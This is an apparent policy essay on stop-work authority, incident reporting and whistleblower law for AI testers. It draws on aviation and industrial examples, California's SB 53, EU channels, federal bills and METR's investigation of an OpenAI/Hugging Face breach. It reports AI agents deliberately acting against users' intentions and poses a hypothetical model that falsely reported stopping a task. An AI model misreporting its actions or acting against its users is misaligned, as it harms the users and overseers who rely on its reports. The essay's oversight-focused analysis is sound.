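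Workers don't always use their authority to stop a job. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in 2010 but carried on after a pressure test gave worrying results. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, workers may not stop a job because they are new, feel intimidated or hear from colleagues that "this is how we've always done it". An article in the trade magazine ISHN adds that workers may ignore the authority when supervisors stress finishing the task.

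There is little evidence on how often people stop a job that is already late, but two studies help explain why workers stop. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) found through fieldwork at a water utility that workers often stopped, usually to decide how to do the job rather than to prevent an accident. Written procedures rarely prompted them to stop.

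Toyota's workers routinely pull a cord that can stop the production line, and most pulls delay work by a few seconds. This suggests people stop work more readily when doing so is an ordinary part of the job. Halting an AI launch is rare and expensive, so a tester who has never stopped anything smaller may find it very hard. A lab could start by letting any tester pause an evaluation for an hour without giving a reason.

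The authority to stop also doesn't help someone who sees no need to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff could apparently have stopped the evaluation on June 27, but they decided it could continue.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Pilots sometimes have to report their own mistakes, which is harder than reporting someone else's. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting program in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 with funding from the FAA.

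Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of errors and near misses. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details, and then they remove anything that could identify the person. The FAA will not fine people or suspend their licenses for a violation it learns of from another source, provided they reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and not shown that the person was unfit for the job. The person must also have had no other violation in the previous five years.

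NASA uses the reports to warn whoever can fix a hazard, such as an airport with confusing runway markings, and it publishes a searchable database. The system has received more than two million reports. Its effect on accidents is hard to measure, because flying has become safer for many other reasons. The number of reports is also a poor measure, since it can rise either because flying has become more dangerous or because people trust the system more.

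An AI equivalent of aviation's incident reporting system could collect admissions that staff now have no reason to make, such as having skipped half of a planned evaluation to meet a launch date. If testers at several labs reported the same shortcut, outsiders would learn that it was common. But the FAA could offer pilots immunity because it was the organization they feared. AI testers mostly fear their employer, so they would need legal protection or a promise from the lab not to punish them. Removing names would also do less to hide a tester's identity at a lab where only three people ran the test. And the system would be too slow to stop a launch later that week, because it looks for patterns across many reports.

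### Reporting channels and gag agreements at AI labs

AI labs have internal reporting channels. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about breaches of the framework. Anthropic also promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer, which matters because the officer helps decide on releases. To judge whether such channels work, outsiders would need to know how many reports staff make and how many change a decision.

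Some employees have had good reason to distrust their employer's promises. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report that OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. They point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

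### Legal protection in California and Europe

Laws can make it safer to report a concern, but few of them require anyone to act on it.

| Law or channel | Whom it covers | Which concerns qualify | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report violations | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 | Large labs must send monthly updates; the authorities have no such duty |
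| European AI Office's channel | People with a professional link to a model's developer | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | The office promises updates on progress |
| Grassley's federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees; a version for the defense bill adds contractors | Substantial and specific danger to health, safety or national security, or a violation of law | No |

California's SB 53, passed by the Legislature in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A tester with one odd result can rarely estimate how many people it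 might harm. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the threshold of 50 victims unprecedented and warns that it may discourage people from reporting.

Testers may have an easier way to report a dropped test. A large lab violates SB 53 if it does not follow its own published safety framework, and any employee can report that without estimating the harm. If a lab drops a test to save time, a tester can report a violation if the framework promised the test, but probably has to argue that dropping it creates a catastrophic risk if the test was only a habit. This gives a lab that wants to avoid such reports a reason to promise less in its framework.

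SB 53 protects these employees when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or certain colleagues. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the law would not clearly protect a tester who took a concern to METR. It also does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even in an emergency.

Contractors have no protection, although labs often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but legislators removed them while amending it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments left fewer people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

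SB 53 makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. Under *California § 1107.1* (2025), they have to show only that their report probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large lab, but an employee can also sue for damages.

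SB 53 requires a lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let these employees report anonymously, tell them every month what it has done, and inform its officers and directors every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to bury a complaint about monitoring that stays weak for months. But a lab that releases models every few weeks could launch one before the first update is due. The lab also only has to report what it has done, even if it has done nothing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

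The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer the office's questions without giving their names. EU whistleblower law was due to protect reports about the AI Act from August 2026. Unlike SB 53, that law covers contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it extends to family members, which could matter to couples who both work in AI. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the channel but might not be able to rely on European employment law if the company retaliated. The European authorities can do more with a report, because the AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model.

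### Federal bills in late 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal proposals. Grassley's office says employees could get their jobs back and receive back pay and damages. An OpenAI tester who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach could probably have met this standard more easily than SB 53's, which would have required predicting 50 victims or a billion dollars of damage.

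In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version of the bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor, the watchdog group POGO (2026) reported in September. House and Senate negotiators may therefore work from a text that senators could not amend on the floor. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

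Another proposal, a Senate AI safety bill, addresses what happens after someone raises a concern. Senators from both parties began negotiating it largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears about the technology, according to people quoted in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. An employee could then take a warning to someone with the power to stop a release.

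The same draft would override state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's House draft on licensed auditors would also override them, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Employees could lose some of SB 53's protections, depending on the final wording. This would be a good trade if the federal replacement were broader, but not if it were weaker or arrived later.

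### Independent investigations after incidents

Investigating after an incident can show why a lab ignored a warning. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log every incident in which agents seriously misbehave and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, search the training data and interview staff. METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months and suggested publishing basic facts sooner.

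METR's own investigation of the breach had much less time and access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also put off limits to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment. It did not examine earlier episodes in training or how OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

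The investigators focused on what the agents did and why. They did not try to explain why staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, or what happened to the two employees' emails. The Challenger commission could question managers under oath about such matters, whereas METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Executives might also reply to warnings more carefully if they expect outsiders to read the emails after an accident.

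### A late anomaly, with and without a process

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Tuesday afternoon, a tester notices that in 3 of 200 trial runs, the model reported that it had stopped a task when it had kept going. The previous model never did this in 200 runs. If the two models were equally prone to the fault, all three failures would still fall on the new one about 12% of the time, so this could be chance. Running each model another 2,000 times would probably show whether the new one is worse, but it would take three days.

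At a lab without a clear process, the tester mentions the failures in the launch team's chat. The launch manager asks whether they are a reason to delay, and the tester says they don't know. The manager asks the head of evaluations to monitor the problem, hears nothing more, and assumes all is well. The head of evaluations assumes the manager has accepted the risk. The model launches on Thursday, although nobody has decided that the fault is acceptable. Another tester, less sure how the manager would react, might never have mentioned the failures.

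A second lab has named a safety officer for the launch who is not responsible for meeting the launch date. The tester sends the officer a short note describing the three failures. The note doesn't have to recommend a delay, so the tester can send it while still uncertain. Under the lab's rules, the note puts the launch on hold. The officer must answer in writing within 24 hours and can lift the hold only by explaining why the fault doesn't matter or how the lab will limit the harm.

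On Wednesday morning a colleague reads the records with the tester and confirms that the failures are real. The officer writes back that the extra runs will go ahead and the launch will move to Monday. If the runs show that the fault is rare and harmless, the lab has lost four days. If the officer had been too busy to answer, the launch would still have waited, whereas at the first lab it would have gone ahead.

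This process could also fail if an officer who wants to please colleagues lifts every hold within minutes, or if a chief executive overrules the officer. The written answers would at least let the board or an outside assessor see how often this happened. No one seems to have tested the whole process at an AI lab.

Managers might object that any nervous tester could hold up a launch. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the fault could be. Suppose each day of delay does the lab 1 unit of harm, releasing the model with a real fault would do 200 units, and the extra runs would reliably reveal the fault. Waiting four days is then worthwhile if the fault has more than a 2% chance of being real. If the fault would do only 10 units of harm, the chance would have to be above 40%. A lab should therefore decide in advance which kinds of problem put a launch on hold, and leave out minor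 ones. If a lab launched 12 models a year and put a third of them on hold for four days each, the delays would total 16 days.
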